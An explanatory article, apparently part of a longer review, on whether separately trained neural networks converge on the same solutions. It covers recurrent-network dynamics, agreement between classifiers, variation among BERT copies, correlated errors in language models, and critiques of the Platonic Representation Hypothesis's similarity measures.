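Even for internal activity, whether the same networks' solutions converge depends on the measure used. They also compared the patterns of activation at each moment, ignoring how one pattern leads to the next. The changes that made the dynamics more similar didn't consistently make these patterns more similar. They argue, reasonably, that the dynamics are the better guide because recurrent networks compute through changes over time.

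### One procedure or several?

We can't infer how many procedures the networks use from their average distance. Suppose 25 of 50 networks follow one procedure and 25 follow another, with a distance of 0 within each group and 1 between groups. The average distance between pairs is 0.51. Fifty variants of a single procedure, each 0.51 away from every other, would have the same average. Huang and colleagues leave tasks with several distinct kinds of solution for later work.

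Some tasks can be learned in more than one way. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that networks with identical training settings fell into a handful of qualitatively different types. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reported several internal structures for the same task and loss, although one feature was largely the same in every run.

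On some tasks, networks may also converge because ordinary training favours one of several solutions that work. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another and penalised each new one if a linear map could predict its activity from that of earlier ones. This produced networks that stored information in constantly changing patterns, rather than in the stable states usually found on these tasks. These alternatives sometimes did better on difficult tests unlike the training data.

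### Agreement between separately trained classifiers

The earlier paper *Task Discovery* (Atanov, Filatov and colleagues, 2022) compared only the networks' answers. It defined a task's agreement score as the probability that two networks, trained on the same labels with different random choices, give the same prediction for a new image.

Twenty tasks split the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two groups of five in different ways, and another 20 gave every image a random label. Networks trained on 45,000 images fitted the labels perfectly in both cases. Two networks trained on random labels agreed on new images only about half the time, as expected by chance. Networks trained on the category-based tasks agreed much more often. This held for a convolutional network, a fully connected network and a vision transformer.

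Within each architecture, the two kinds of task differed only in their labels. An architecture's bias is therefore not enough to make networks agree; the labels must also follow a pattern that the networks can learn.

A high score can also simply result from accuracy, since two networks that are nearly always right can't disagree often. Atanov and colleagues therefore describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient for good test accuracy, since networks can agree on wrong answers. The score is harder to interpret for small training sets, where agreement on random labels rose. The researchers suggest that networks trained on so few images barely change from their starting points, which would make them similar for reasons unrelated to the data.

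They then searched for new ways to label the same images that would give a high agreement score, and found many. One seemed to sort the images by their background. They also used these labellings to divide the images into training and test sets so that networks trained on the training set failed on the test set. Consistent answers therefore don't show that networks have learned the rule a person had in mind.

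### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found much larger differences among networks with nearly equal test accuracy. They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same examples, but they differed in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer.

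On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. A harder test used sentence pairs in which shared words are a misleading clue. For instance, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the two sentences contain the same words. On examples that swap the subject and object in this way, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the copies.

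A rule based on shared words and a rule based on grammar can both do well on the standard test, so a good score didn't show which one a copy had learned. McCoy and colleagues suggested that training has many equally attractive end points, and that networks may need stronger built-in biases to generalise consistently.

Newer language models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Accuracy alone can't produce this agreement, because the 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their architectures and developers differed.

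These results are compatible with those for BERT, because Kim and colleagues compared answers to standard questions, while the BERT copies differed most on examples designed to separate two rules. Language models also learn from overlapping text, so they could pick up the same misconceptions without processing questions the same way.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) go further and propose that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of the real world. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and larger networks recover more of the reality behind them.

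To compare a vision model with a language model, they used 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that the vision model represents most similarly. They then used the language model to find the ten captions most similar to that image's caption, and counted how many of these captions belonged to the ten images. If three do, the score for that image and caption is 0.3. The alignment score is the average over all 1,024 pairs. Unrelated models would score about 0.01.

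Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could solve more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that were better at predicting text also aligned better with vision models. But the highest of these alignment scores was only about 0.16, which means the models shared fewer than two of every ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

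They give three reasons to expect convergence. The first is the contravariance principle. The second is that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if one exists. The third is simplicity bias, which they include because networks could fit the same data with quite different representations.

In a simplified world, they can derive the shared representation. They consider networks that learn to recognise which observations tend to occur close together. In an ideal network of this kind, the inner product of two representations (a standard measure of their similarity) is, up to a constant,

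$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur together. If each has a probability of 10% and they occur together 5% of the time, the value is $\ln 5$, or about 1.6. If they are independent, it is 0. Suppose every event in the world has exactly one image and exactly one caption. Images then occur together exactly as often as their captions do, so the ideal vision and language networks have the same inner products.

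Real captions leave out much of what an image contains, and some ideas are hard to put in a picture. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that two models can't reach the same representation if their data contain different information. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) raises a more basic objection. The distribution of events in the world is not itself a representation, so it is unclear what the networks are supposed to converge to.

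### How much of the trend comes from the measure?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some measures make larger models look more similar even when the models are unrelated. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among all items at once, is one such measure. It can be high by chance when a representation has many more dimensions than there are items. Depth causes a separate problem, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 40-layer models give 1,600.

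To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so that each belonged to the wrong image and repeated the whole comparison many times. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed, a score $s$ above $\tau$ becomes

$$\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

With $\tau = 0.25$, for example, a score of 0.30 falls to 0.07.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree about which items are close to each other, but not about the overall arrangement or the distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that performance is linked to similarity only on the nearest-neighbour measure.

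Even the nearest-neighbour result depends on the number of items. For a picture of a car, a collection of a thousand pictures may contain only one other car, so both models pick it. With millions of pictures, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million. The score for ten neighbours between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the measure still worked at that size.

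When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of items, the score between images and text stayed stable as the collection grew. The original test used the nearest 10 of 1,024 items, which is also about 1%. The original evidence, including the part that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction, is therefore about broad categories. Vision and language models both represent cars as similar to other cars, but they differ on which car is most similar to a given one.

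Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that the recent ones no longer aligned better with vision as they improved on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this to the captions. The correlation between alignment and scores on a general knowledge test was 0.46 with the short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a model had cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Alignment did not correlate significantly with scores on school mathematics problems.

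With informative captions, the alignment between vision and language models also exceeded 0.3, about double the figure Huh and colleagues reported but well below the roughly 0.5 found between two models of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues counted ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their reply supports the trend only for broad categories. Koepke and colleagues had tried captions of up to 500 words and found that the benefit levelled off between 100 and 250 words.

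### Shared data

Shuffling the captions corrects for coincidental similarity, but it doesn't explain the agreement that remains or remove similarity that comes from overlapping data. Vision and language models both learn largely from the internet, where people photograph and describe the same things. Koepke and colleagues therefore consider agreement on broad categories unsurprising.

Huh and colleagues could reply that overlapping data are part of their explanation, since images and text reflect the same world. That is fair, but it weakens the evidence that a task forces its solution. If models are alike because people chose similar images and text to train them on, models trained on a different selection might not be. Testing this would require training models of the same size on data with more and less overlap.

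Results from other kinds of data suggest that the selection matters. If image and text models shared one representation, we should be able to match their representations without any paired examples. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, tried this on five datasets. It worked on a popular collection of everyday photographs and failed on the other four, which included sound recordings, chest X-rays and CT scans. Medical images were the hardest to match because their representations shared only a small part of their variation with the text.

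### From similar representations to a shared algorithm

A similarity score can't show whether two networks use the same algorithm. Suppose two networks add modulo 59 by placing the numbers on a circle, each using a single frequency. At frequency 1, the two nearest neighbours of 0 are 1 and 58. At frequency 17, they are 7 and 52. If one network uses frequency 1 and the other uses 17, their nearest-neighbour score for two neighbours is 0, even if they then combine the numbers in the same way. But a Clock network and a Pizza network with the same frequency can have identical circles, and therefore a score of 1, while combining the numbers differently.

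Some similarity is also unavoidable. Any network that predicts a sequence perfectly has to distinguish the same causal states, however it computes them, and any network that describes photographs well probably has to distinguish cars from dogs. Similar representations are therefore good evidence that two networks make similar distinctions, but much weaker evidence about how they compute those distinctions or use them.

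It is also hard to tell what a representation is about. A pattern of activation that appears for dogs, and also for foxes at dusk, might represent "dog" with some mistakes, or "dog or fox at dusk" with none. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on correlations between activations can't show which reading is correct. Two networks' patterns could match under either reading.

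Model stitching provides somewhat stronger evidence because it tests whether one network can use another's representations. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, with a simple trained layer in between, and check whether the combination still works. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi in which it did, for networks trained on different sets of photographs. The later layers could therefore use the other network's representations, but either half could still compute its part in more than one way.

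Different language models may be much more alike in their representations than in their algorithms. Koepke and colleagues gave six models the same image captions and compared how they ranked the similarities within each category. Correlations between models from different families ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. But Sun and Toneva found little sign that GPT-2 and Pythia share an algorithm. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive. Measuring both kinds of similarity in the same models would show how often they occur together.
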